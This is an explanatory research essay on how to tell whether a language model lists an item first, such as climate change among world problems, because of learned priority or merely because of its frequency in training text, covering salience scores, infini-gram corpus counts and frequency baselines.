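# Separating salience from training-text frequency in what language models recall first

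## What a model's free recall is and why text frequency confounds it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people use a version that answers questions and carries out requests. Asked to "List the most important problems facing the world", a model might name climate change first, then poverty, then war, with antibiotic resistance ninth. This order might be a ranking by importance, which would suggest that training has disposed the model to treat climate change as graver than antibiotic resistance. Researchers who want to know what values or concerns a model has acquired have good reason to use open requests like this one, because they supply no options that could steer the answer.

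Climate change also appears in an enormous amount of the text that language models learn from. A model with no disposition to treat the topic as important might still name it first, because those words so often follow words like the ones in the prompt. Text frequency is therefore a confounder, meaning that it plausibly influences what a model lists and is also correlated with importance, since people tend to write more about what they think matters. The list alone can't show whether a topic came first because of its frequency or because the model treats it as important.

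### How a model writes a list

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) gives the example of "ostrich", which one older model splits into "ostr" and "ich".

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run the program over a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to whichever token actually came next. Take some context c that occurs many times in the corpus, and let f(x | c) be the share of those occurrences in which token x follows. If the model gives x the probability p(x | c), its average penalty in that context is

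−Σ f(x | c) log p(x | c),

and this sum is smallest when p equals f. So if the words "the biggest problem facing the world is" led on to "climate" in 30% of their appearances, a perfectly trained model would give "climate" a probability of 30%. Nothing in this calculation refers to importance. Real models only approximate the ideal, and most prompts of any length never occur word for word in the corpus, so a model has to generalise from text that is similar in some way. Which text counts as similar is a large part of the argument about which frequency matters.

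A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. When asked for world problems, it may respond with a list, or it may continue the text as if the request were the first question on an exam. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Post-training can also change which items the model lists first, intentionally or not.

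When the model writes, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process starts again with the longer text. For a list of items x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on after a prompt q, the probability of the whole list is

P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × P(x₃ | q, x₁, x₂) × …

where each item's own probability is in turn a product over its tokens.

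The rule for picking a continuation can greatly change how often an item comes first. Suppose the model gives climate change a probability of 0.40 as the first item and poverty 0.35, ignoring the split into tokens. If the software draws in proportion to the probabilities, about 40% of lists will open with climate change. If it always takes the most probable continuation, every list will, and even a thousand lists won't show that poverty was almost as likely.

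Items after the first are also harder to interpret because each depends on those already written. Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, gave Llama 2 Chat, a small assistant model, lists of animals that people had written and measured how widely its probabilities were spread over possible next animals. The spread was narrow within a group of related animals and jumped when the writer switched groups. In the same way, a model could list biodiversity loss second among world problems mainly because it had listed climate change first. Analysing only the first item in each list avoids this problem but discards most of the data.

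### Salience, learned priority and the gap between them

In free recall, a language model is asked to list members of a category without being given options. Recall order is each item's position in the list, usually summarised over many sampled lists. Psychologists also use "free recall" for remembering a list one has just studied. Christian, Bickley and colleagues gave people lists of 25 nouns to write down from memory, and there too recall correlated with how common the words were in print.

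Salience is how readily a model recalls an item, whatever the cause. Climate change is salient for a model that names it early and often, even if the whole effect comes from word counts in the training text. A learned priority implies much more than salience. It is a disposition to treat an item as important that also shows in behaviour other than listing, such as dividing a budget between causes or choosing which of two projects to recommend.

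Residual salience is the part of an item's recall that a frequency baseline does not predict. The baseline is the recall researchers would expect if only a stated kind of text frequency mattered. If the baseline predicts that antibiotic resistance will appear in 5% of lists and the model names it in 30%, the residual is 25 percentage points. The residual depends on the baseline, so counting frequency differently in the same corpus could shrink it or make it negative.

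### Four reasons an item may come first

The simplest reason is high global frequency, which means the item occurs often in the whole training corpus. "War" appears often in histories, novels, news reports and game manuals, most of which have nothing to do with ranking the world's problems. Misra and colleagues point out that a model can prefer one item to another just because the training corpus contains it more often.

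Text frequency can only explain the order of items that belong to the category. In *Cognitive Modeling of Semantic Fluency Using Transformers*, Nighojkar, Khlyzova and Licato (2022) tried to predict the next item in people's lists of fruits, tools, animals and other categories. One of their methods guessed the most common words on the internet, and it never succeeded, even with five guesses per item. Within a category, overall counts can still be badly misleading. Heineman and colleagues at first weighted animals by their counts in Wikipedia, which made "human" the most typical animal by a wide margin, because people write about humans constantly but seldom as an example of an animal. Only 9% of the 141 students whose lists they used had named it.

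That failure leads to prompt-conditioned frequency, which is how often an item occurs in text that resembles the prompt or contains its subject. The phrase "antibiotic resistance" is rare in general but common in reports on threats to global health. For a base model, this is probably the most serious rival explanation to a learned priority, since pretraining directly fits the model's probabilities to what follows in contexts like the prompt. Heineman and colleagues matched people's lists better when they replaced the Wikipedia counts with counts of how often each animal appeared in the students' own lists. Those counts measure prompt-conditioned frequency very directly, but the comparison is partly circular because they came from the lists that the method was trying to match.

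Sometimes a model names an item first because it heads a list the model has memorised. A model asked for the planets will very likely start with Mercury, though Earth must occur in far more text. The same can happen with world problems. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals begin with poverty, hunger, health and education, and climate action is number 13. A model that names those first four in order is probably reproducing the goals, and hunger's position then has little to do with how often the corpus mentions it. The frequency of the whole sequence matters here, and counts of single items miss it. One sign of a memorised list is that several adjacent items keep the same order across sampled lists.

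Finally, a model may list an item first even though it is no more common than its rivals by any of these counts and heads no familiar list. Something else in training has then given it weight. For example, if the people who rated answers during post-training tended to prefer those that opened with threats to human life, the model might list such threats earlier even though the pretraining corpus mentions them no more often. This is the case that matters to researchers looking for learned priorities, but it is also the hardest to establish, because undercounting an item produces the same result. If a researcher searched for "climate change" and forgot "global warming", climate change would seem to come up more readily than its frequency predicts.

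All of these can be true of one item at once. Climate change is common in general text, more common in text about world problems, and present in most official lists, and a model could also have a learned priority for it. So showing that frequency is enough to explain its position doesn't show that the model lacks that priority. Researchers can measure the frequencies with tools such as infini-gram, a search engine that counts token sequences of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens. They can then build a baseline from the whole corpus or from the text nearest the prompt. But subtracting this baseline may also remove some of the salience they want to measure, because writers' sense of what matters helped produce the counts.

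### Free listing and category norms in human research

The problem of scoring lists predates language models. Anthropologists ask people to list everything they can think of in a domain, a method called free listing. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2016), in *AnthroTools*, mention studies of wildflowers, plants that treat intestinal worms, and what people think gods like and dislike. Psychologists have used nearly the same task to compile category norms, which are tables of how many people name each member of a category, for use in memory experiments.

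The standard score in free listing is Smith's salience index, or Smith's S. An item in position k of a list of n items scores (n + 1 − k)/n, so the first item always scores 1 and the last scores 1/n. A list that omits the item contributes zero. S is the sum of the scores divided by the number of lists. Here is the calculation for climate change over three short invented lists:

| List | Items in order | Position of climate change | Score |
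|---|---|---|---|
| A | climate change, poverty, war, pandemics | 1 of 4 | (4 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1.00 |
| B | poverty, climate change, inequality, war, hunger | 2 of 5 | (5 + 1 − 2)/5 = 0.80 |
| C | war, poverty, hunger | absent | 0 |

The scores sum to 1.80, so S is 1.80/3 = 0.60. Poverty scores 0.75, 1.00 and 0.67 on the same lists, so its S is about 0.81. Both items come first on exactly one list, but poverty has the higher S because it appears on all three.

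The index mixes how often an item appears with how early it appears. An item that came third in every one of several five-item lists would also score 0.60, despite a very different pattern of recall from climate change above. List length also affects the score. An item in second place gets 0.50 in a list of two and 0.95 in a list of twenty, so values from a prompt that asks for three problems and one that asks for twenty are not comparable. Short lists also miss items. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of free lists in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*. Ten respondents who listed everything they could think of produced 95% of the most salient items, compared with 53% when the analysis kept only three answers per person. S is also an estimate from a sample, but Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*,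 complain that most free-list studies report it without any measure of uncertainty. They recommend resampling the lists to see how much the value changes.

The index measures something different in models than in people. Over a group of people, a high S means that many of them share the item. Over a thousand lists from one model, S describes the probabilities of a single system rather than the opinions of a thousand respondents.

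It makes sense to combine how often and how early a word is given into one number because the two usually go together in people's lists. Later psychologists credit Bousfield and Barclay (1950), in *The relationship between order and frequency of occurrence of restricted associative responses*, with showing that the most common responses also tend to come early. Brown (1972), in *Studies in Word Listing*, checked this with 200 students at the University of Aberdeen, who had one minute for each of 28 categories. For each category he correlated the number of students who gave a word with the word's average position, once for words that at least 10 students gave and once for words that at least 20 gave. All 56 correlations were negative, with medians of −.64 and −.76. They ranged from −.96 for precious stones to −.03 for things that are large and flat, a category people have little practice with.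 When Brown split his students into two halves, the halves agreed closely on how many people gave each word but much less on its position, which suggests that a stable recall order requires many lists.

In this research, "frequency" means the number of people whose lists include an item, not the number of times it appears in text, so the correlation does not by itself show that text frequency drives recall. But Weller and colleagues note that salient terms are also more common in everyday language, so the confounder is present in human data too.

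Researchers who study human subjects have nevertheless inferred importance from salience. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) recommends the method for "identifying shared priorities" in public health and describes salience as indicating how important an item is to the respondents. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane more carefully describe salience as "cognitive accessibility and/or importance", which allows for a salient item that is not a priority.

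Researchers can ask people how important each attribute is and compare the answers with the order in which they mention them. Hensley (2000), in *Order of elicited responses on a questionnaire*, had two groups of American students, 88 and 329 of them, list attributes and also rank them by importance. About a third of the attributes had the same place in both orders, and about two thirds were within one place. With lists of five, chance alone would produce an exact match for a fifth of the items and a match within one place for just over half, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. Order of mention does seem to carry some information about importance in people, but not enough to replace asking them directly.

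Brown's categories of first names show how recall might depart from frequency. The link between a name's position in the lists and its number of mentions was unusually weak there. Brown suggested that students may have started with their own names and those of family and friends, common or not, and then turned to common names. If so, a student who wrote "Morag" before "Margaret" was following a personal connection that could not be predicted from name frequencies. To confirm this, Brown would have needed information from outside the list, such as the name of the student's sister.

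## Counting how often an item is mentioned in training text

A frequency baseline needs a count of how many times the model's training text mentions each item. For an item such as "antibiotic resistance", that means searching trillions of tokens for the phrase and its variants. Rereading the whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long, so infini-gram sorts the corpus once, in advance.

### How infini-gram finds a phrase

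Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built the engine around a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Take a corpus of six words, "to be or not to be". It has six starting positions, and alphabetical order puts them like this:

| Row | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
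| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Sorting puts both occurrences of "to be" together in rows 5 and 6, and it would do the same for any phrase in any corpus. The engine then needs only two binary searches, one for the first row that begins with the phrase and one for the last. To find the first "to be", it can start at row 3 and drop rows 1 to 3, because "not" comes before "to" alphabetically. Row 5 matches and row 4 doesn't, so row 5 is the first. The other search ends at row 6, so the count is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2.

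Each comparison halves the rows that remain, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 20 milliseconds or less per count for phrases of up to 1,000 tokens. The index uses seven bytes of disk space per token, two for the token itself and five for its place in the sorted list, which makes it 3.5 times as large as the tokenised text alone. It is sorted by the numbers that stand for tokens rather than alphabetically by word, but this doesn't affect the counts.

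For very large corpora, the engine splits the text into parts and adds up their counts. Researchers can add counts from two corpora in the same way, or subtract a subset's counts, as long as the indexes use the same tokenizer and the added corpora share no text.

### Which corpora have an index

The public search service covers several open corpora. Its documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, gives these sizes, measured with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 model:

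| Corpus | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| All training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 3,164 | 4,611 |
| OLMo Mix 1124 | 3,081 | 4,575 |
| DCLM-baseline | 2,948 | 4,342 |
| Dolma v1.7 | 3,403 | 2,605 |
| RedPajama | 931 | 1,386 |
| The Pile (training set) | 211 | 383 |
| C4 (training set) | 365 | 198 |

Several released models were trained on exactly these texts. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models were trained on OLMo Mix 1124 in their main pretraining stage. Pythia, a set of research models with up to 12 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, as were the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J. *Dolma* (2024) presented an early version of the Dolma corpus and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on it. RedPajama, by contrast, is an outside attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model.

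The table's first row covers every training stage of one assistant. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text) and 1.6 billion for post-training. Pretraining supplies over 99% of the total, so a count over all stages barely reflects post-training. The index also leaves out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data, so it measures how much text contains an item, which can differ from how many times the model was trained on that text.

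Corpora can overlap, so adding their counts together can count the same text twice. The documentation lists 364,868,892 documents for C4, and Liu and colleagues give the same number for the C4 portion of RedPajama, so adding those two indexes would count all of C4 twice. Token totals also depend on the tokenizer. A sample of Dolma with 13 million documents has 9.2 billion tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer but 8.0 billion under OLMo's, so the mention count and token total used to calculate a rate per million tokens should come from the same index.

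Indexes can also disappear. infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced Dolma v1.7 on 28 June and scheduled the removal of v1.6 for 7 July, so researchers who publish a count should name the index it came from. Some open models, such as Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, have no index on the list. The European Open Source AI Index links to the released pretraining data of the 32B version, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the first training stage of the 7B version at 5.93 trillion tokens. At seven bytes per token, indexing that stage would take about 42 terabytes of disk. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further 100 billion tokens of mid-training, much of it synthetic text, which would also need an index.

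### From a phrase to an item

To count mentions of an item, a researcher must first decide which phrases refer to it. The researcher could reasonably treat "global warming" or "sea level rise" as climate change or as a separate problem, but must make the same choice for the corpus and the model's lists. If the researcher scores a list containing "global warming" as naming climate change, the corpus count for climate change must include "global warming" too.

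The next step is to list the surface forms, including capitalised versions, because the engine treats "Climate" and "climate" as different text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, searched for each phrase in lower case and as it appears at the start of a sentence, repeated the search with straight and curly apostrophes where needed, and added the results. It also published the corpus totals used to divide the counts.

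Here is how the count might go for climate change, with invented numbers in millions:

| Surface form | Lower case | Sentence start | Title case | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climate change | 9.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| global warming | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| climate crisis | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| anthropogenic climate change | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds nothing to the total because the first row already counts every "anthropogenic climate change" as a mention of "climate change". The total is 15 million, and its natural logarithm is about 16.5. Suppose antibiotic resistance has 500,000 mentions, with a logarithm of about 13.1. The difference of 3.4 means that climate change is mentioned 30 times as often. Logarithms suit these counts because they turn ratios into differences, and counts can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Corpus size doesn't affect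 these differences when all the counts come from one corpus, since dividing every count by the same total lowers every logarithm by the same amount.

If the researcher had searched only for lower-case "climate change", the count would have been 9 million and the logarithm 16.0. An error of 0.5 is small beside a gap of 3.4, but it could reverse the order of two items with similar frequencies. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers can either drop items with no matches or add one to every count, and should report which they did.

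Many words for world problems also have other meanings. "War" appears in "price war" and "Star Wars", and "security" in "social security" and "password security". "AMR" can stand for antimicrobial resistance, but also for adaptive mesh refinement, a method in numerical computing. Infini-gram can retrieve the text around a match, so a researcher can read a random sample and estimate how many matches have the intended meaning. If 40 of 100 passages with "war" are about armed conflict, a raw count of 10 million gives an estimate of 4 million. The margin of error on that 40% is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 5 million.

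Researchers also have to decide how to count copied text. When 1,000 websites carry the same news agency story, infini-gram counts its mention of climate change 1,000 times. This is right for a baseline if all 1,000 copies were in the training data, because the model trained on each of them. But it would overstate how many writers thought climate change worth mentioning. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for examining large corpora, including a way to find duplicates, so researchers can see how much of a count comes from copies.

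The number of times an item is mentioned can differ greatly from the number of documents that mention it. The average document in the corpora that Liu and colleagues first indexed has 857 tokens, but they found some with as many as 20 million. A single long report could mention climate change 2,000 times. Pretraining fits the model to every token, which is a reason to count every mention. But once a document has mentioned climate change, further mentions are easy to predict and probably teach the model little about when to raise the subject. A document count may therefore be closer to what matters in free recall. Reporting results for both counts would show whether the choice affects them.

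### Queries that return the wrong number

infini-gram turns a query into tokens and finds only the places where the corpus has those same tokens. A search for "a" therefore returns the number of times the word "a" occurs, not the letter. Llama 2's tokenizer joins a word to the space before it, so "war" after a space and "war" after an opening quotation mark may be different tokens, and a search for one can miss the other. Plurals are awkward for the same reason. If the tokenizer writes "pandemics" as the tokens of "pandemic" plus an ending, then a search for the singular already includes the plural, and adding the two counts would be a mistake. If it splits the plural elsewhere, the singular search misses it. The service returns the tokens of each query, which makes this easy to check.

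The engine can also count places where two phrases occur near each other, using queries that join them with AND. Searching for "biggest problems" AND "antibiotic resistance" is one rough way to measure prompt-conditioned frequency. The phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other by default, and infini-gram lets users raise this limit to 1,000. Even at the maximum, a report with "the world's biggest problems" in its title and antibiotic resistance ten pages later isn't counted. OR binds more tightly than AND, contrary to the usual convention in logic, so "climate change OR global warming AND problem" finds either name of the topic near "problem".

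When a phrase in an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Suppose 50 million documents contain "war" and 1,000 of them have "antibiotic resistance" nearby. The sample covers one document in every thousand, so on average it will include one of the 1,000. About 37% of such samples will include none, and the engine will report zero. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as a search that can fail this way. Raising the limit to 500,000, the highest value allowed, would increase the expected number to ten and make a false zero very unlikely. The service marks these counts as approximate, so researchers who record that mark can tell which zeros may be false.

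### Counting a thing or counting its name

Adding up the counts for an item's surface forms assumes that mentions under one name affect how the model handles another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption. It asked about facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as a person's occupation or birthplace, using different names for each fact's subject. The names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The dataset pairs each of its 14,672 facts with the article's title, which the researchers call the canonical name, and with one or more of 15,888 alternatives, including pseudonyms, abbreviations, spelling variants and common mistakes. Each question is worded in two ways, which makes 61,120 questions in total.

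The researchers tested 13 models. Ten had open training data: four sizes of Pythia, four of OLMo 2 and two of OpenSciRef trained on the Pile. The others were Qwen 3 30B-A3B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt began with 15 solved examples about other kinds of facts.

Changing only the name often changed whether the answer was right. Pythia 12B correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ, but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. It could also do better with the less official name. The model said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly said that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer. Aliases and abbreviations reduced accuracy more than small spelling changes did, and initials such as "NYT" were among the hardest.

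For the ten open models, Nishida and colleagues then compared accuracy with how often the corpus mentions the person or thing under any name and how often it does so under the name in the question. They counted mentions with entity linking software, which identifies what each name in a text refers to, so that a mention of another David would not count for Guetta. They ran it on the Pile and on a random tenth of OLMo Mix 1124. They also tested the OLMo 2 models as they stood at the end of the first training stage, so that the counted text matched the text those models had learned from.

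The two frequencies are correlated, since a much-discussed person will usually have a frequent main name. To separate them, the researchers used partial correlations. They fitted accuracy and the logarithm of total frequency each to the logarithm of the name's frequency, then correlated what was left over. They also did the reverse, to see whether the name's frequency mattered once the total was known. In this table, "total" is the partial correlation of total frequency with accuracy, and "name" is that of the particular name's frequency:

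| Model | All: total | All: name | Canonical: total | Canonical: name | Alternative: total | Alternative: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |
| OpenSciRef 0.4B | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.197 | −0.084 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
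| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.141 | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.161 | −0.050 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.124 | −0.008 | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.141 | −0.013 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |

Total frequency kept a significant positive correlation in every model and every group of names. For canonical names, the name's own frequency added nothing useful once the total was known. For alternative names, it added something in most models, and in the two largest OLMo 2 models it mattered slightly more than the total. When the researchers kept only alternative names with more than ten mentions, total frequency was still significant in all ten models, but the name's own frequency was significant only in OLMo 2.

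These effects are small. The largest, 0.197, accounts for less than 4% of the variation left after the control. The frequency analysis covers only about 14% of the dataset, because the researchers dropped names that the software never found in the corpus. Answering a question about a named person is also a different task from bringing up a topic unprompted. The results still support adding up surface forms by default, since mentions of "global warming" probably affect how a model treats "climate change", but they don't support discarding the separate counts. In a further test, Pythia 12B judged whether two names referred to the same thing and scored 0.522, where guessing would score 0.5, so a small model may not connect "AMR" with antibiotic resistance at all.

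### Other ways to search

*What's In My Big Data?* searches with Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine, and can also tabulate a corpus's most common phrases. It covers 35 terabytes of text with an index about twice that size, according to *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The infini-gram mini system needs only 0.44 bytes of index for each byte of text because it compresses the text and keeps only part of the suffix array. It is slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports using it to index 83 terabytes, including monthly collections of web pages from January to July 2025.

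infini-gram mini, the smaller index, matches characters rather than tokens, so a search for "war" also counts "software", "toward" and "award". Putting a space on each side excludes those words but misses "war" before a comma or full stop. Its *API Endpoint* also offers no AND queries, which makes the tool much less useful for measuring prompt-conditioned frequency.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows up to ten documents for each. It doesn't give a frequency for every item, but it could show that a list of world problems copies a published one. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. Exact matching is also unreliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in computer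 code split the matches into short pieces, so that the true source no longer ranked first. A memorised list could go undetected in the same way if the model had changed "hunger" to "food insecurity".

A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), searches for wording similar to the query. It represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words with related uses, and matches can differ from the query by replaced, inserted or dropped words. Most searches of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus took under 0.3 seconds. The tool could help a researcher find surface forms they hadn't thought of, but it shouldn't replace an exact count, because related words often name different things. It gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, and a search for "antibiotic resistance" could also return "insecticide resistance".

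### When the training data are secret

None of these tools can search the actual training data of most of the best-known assistants. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by infini-gram's lead developer, suggests using open corpora such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb as a proxy. How good the proxy must be depends on how large the difference in frequency is. If climate change is mentioned 30 times as often as antibiotic resistance in every open corpus, it is very likely to be far more common in a secret corpus drawn largely from the same web. If one item is mentioned only 20% more often than another, a proxy can't show which is more common in the actual training data.

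Even open corpora differ by more than that. Both search services use "University of Washington" as an example in their documentation. The phrase occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama and 3.20 million times in DCLM-baseline, or 1.70 and 0.74 times per million tokens. These two reasonable proxies therefore differ by a factor of 2.3, or 0.83 in natural logarithms. The services match text differently, but the DCLM count comes from character matching, which can only add matches, so the true gap is at least this large.

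A corpus's mix of sources can favour whole subjects. About 35 million of the Pile's 211 million documents come from PubMed, a collection of medical and biological research, while RedPajama has no PubMed section. Antibiotic resistance is therefore likely to look more common in the Pile than in a corpus of general web pages. A researcher who used the Pile to estimate frequencies for a model trained mainly on web pages would predict too much recall of antibiotic resistance and could miss a real residual. The Pile also dates from 2020, so it can't show how often people have written about any problem since then.

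An open corpus can't show how often an item occurs in a developer's licensed books, private data or synthetic text, or how many times the developer repeated each source during training. It also can't substitute for the post-training data, which may affect an assistant's lists far more than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues saw signs of a mismatch between corpus and training data when they compared machine-written text with phrase counts from the Pile. Text from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, matched those counts more closely than text from Llama 2, whose training data are unknown.

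Researchers can estimate how much error a proxy corpus introduces. *Who Put the I in AI?* used Dolma v1.7 to stand in for OLMo 2's training data and described the resulting rates as approximate. But infini-gram also lists OLMo Mix 1124, the actual pretraining mixture, so researchers could compute OLMo 2's residuals from both corpora and see which items change rank. For a model whose training data is secret, the closest substitute is to repeat the analysis with several open corpora. If the model recalls an item more than its frequency in DCLM predicts but less than its frequency in RedPajama predicts, the item gives no evidence of anything beyond frequency.

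## Overall frequency and frequency given the prompt as baselines

A frequency baseline uses counts of mentions to predict what a model will recall. The simplest baseline is an item's count divided by the total count for all the items under study. Suppose a corpus mentions climate change 15 million times, antibiotic resistance 0.5 million times, and eighteen other world problems 84.5 million times in total. If only overall mentions mattered, climate change would come first in 15% of a model's lists and antibiotic resistance in 0.5%.

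Narrower counts work the same way. This table lists the baselines from the loosest, which ignores the prompt, to the strictest, which use its exact wording. C is a count, i is the item, j ranges over the items under study, w is a key word and q is the prompt.

| Baseline | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Global count | C(i) / Σ C(j) | Does the model name what its training text mentions most? |
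| Count in documents on the subject | C(i in those documents) / Σ C(j in those documents) | Does it name what writers on this subject mention most? |
| Co-occurrence in a window | C(i near w) / Σ C(j near w) | Does it name what appears close to the prompt's key words? |
| Continuation | C(q followed by i) / C(q) | Does it continue the prompt as the corpus does? |
| ∞-gram | C(s followed by i) / C(s), where s is the longest ending of q in the corpus | Does it continue as the corpus does after as much of the prompt as the corpus contains? |

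Further down the table, the counts come closer to the model's actual task, but they also become much smaller.

### Counts that ignore word order

Even the overall frequency of single words in the training text can affect what a model does. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on different selections of documents from DCLM. The selections varied in how closely their word frequencies matched those of seven multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the mismatch, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. These tests don't measure free recall, but the result is a reason not to dismiss plain word counts as a baseline.

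Counting only documents on the subject excludes novels and game manuals that mention war without discussing world problems. The researcher needs a rule for which documents qualify, such as containing "global challenges" or "biggest problems". A short list of phrases will miss relevant documents, but lengthening it will let in many that use a phrase only in passing. The rule can be simpler for factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. This count correlated strongly with whether models answered correctly.

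A window count is stricter, because the item must appear near the prompt's key words and not just somewhere in the same document. infini-gram's AND queries supply these counts, but a prompt with several key words also needs a way to combine them. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used naive Bayes, which treats the key words as independent pieces of evidence. For k key words, the score of item i is

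C(i, w₁) × C(i, w₂) × … × C(i, wₖ) / C(i)^(k − 1),

where C(i, w₁) is the number of times i occurs within 1,000 tokens of w₁. They tried it on 719 medical exam questions, each describing a patient and offering five diagnoses. GPT-4o picked out five clinical concepts from each description, and the formula then chose the diagnosis with the highest score. With counts from Dolma it got 46.7% of the questions right. OLMo Instruct 7B, an assistant with Dolma as its pretraining corpus, got 44.1%, and guessing would get 20%.

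These scores don't show that the model was doing something like counting, because the formula and the model were both right on only 24.8% of the questions, little more than the 20.6% expected if their successes had been unrelated. A recall baseline could mislead in the same way if it predicted a realistic mix of common and rare items but chose the wrong items. Researchers should therefore compare a baseline with the model's lists item by item.

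Naive Bayes has other weaknesses when the items are world problems. "War" often occurs near "world" because of the phrase "World War", which has nothing to do with naming war as a problem. Zero counts also have a large effect on the scores. Jia and colleagues add 0.001 to every count so that one zero doesn't eliminate an answer, but a key word with no matches still lowers the score about a thousandfold compared with a key word that has one match. A false zero from an approximate AND query could therefore push an item to the bottom of the predicted order.

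### The corpus's own continuation of the prompt

The continuation baseline uses the corpus itself as a simple language model:

P(i | q) = C(q followed by i) / C(q)

If "the biggest problem facing the world is" occurs 200 times and "climate change" comes next in 30 of them, climate change has a probability of 15%. Dividing the two counts works for items of any length, because the share of occurrences followed by "climate", multiplied by the share of those that go on with "change", is the share followed by "climate change". infini-gram's probability query gives only the share for the last token, so for longer items the researcher should make two ordinary counts and divide them. Many of the 200 occurrences will continue with "the" or "not" without naming an item, so the researcher must rescale the items' probabilities to add up to 100% before comparing them with the model's lists.

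This method works best with short contexts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave two OLMo 2 models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was a past form like "was" or a present or future form like "is" or "will". In samples of the training text, they then counted the verb forms directly after the same words and, separately, the verb forms anywhere in the same sentence as the year. Both counts matched the models' probabilities better than the overall frequency of each tense did. Cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, was 0.12 lower with the exact-wording count and 0.33 lower with the same-sentence count.

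The counts also changed with the training data. The researchers defined the current year as the first year for which present and future forms were more likely than past ones. Between OLMo 2's two pretraining stages, it rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model, from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one, and from 2020 to 2024 in the exact-wording count.

A count taken from a different kind of sentence was much worse at predicting the models' answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues also had the models continue texts that ended with words such as "The year is". After the first pretraining stage, the average answers were 2015 and 2016, although the most frequent year after "In" in that stage's text was 2008. An item that is common in one construction isn't necessarily the usual continuation of another.

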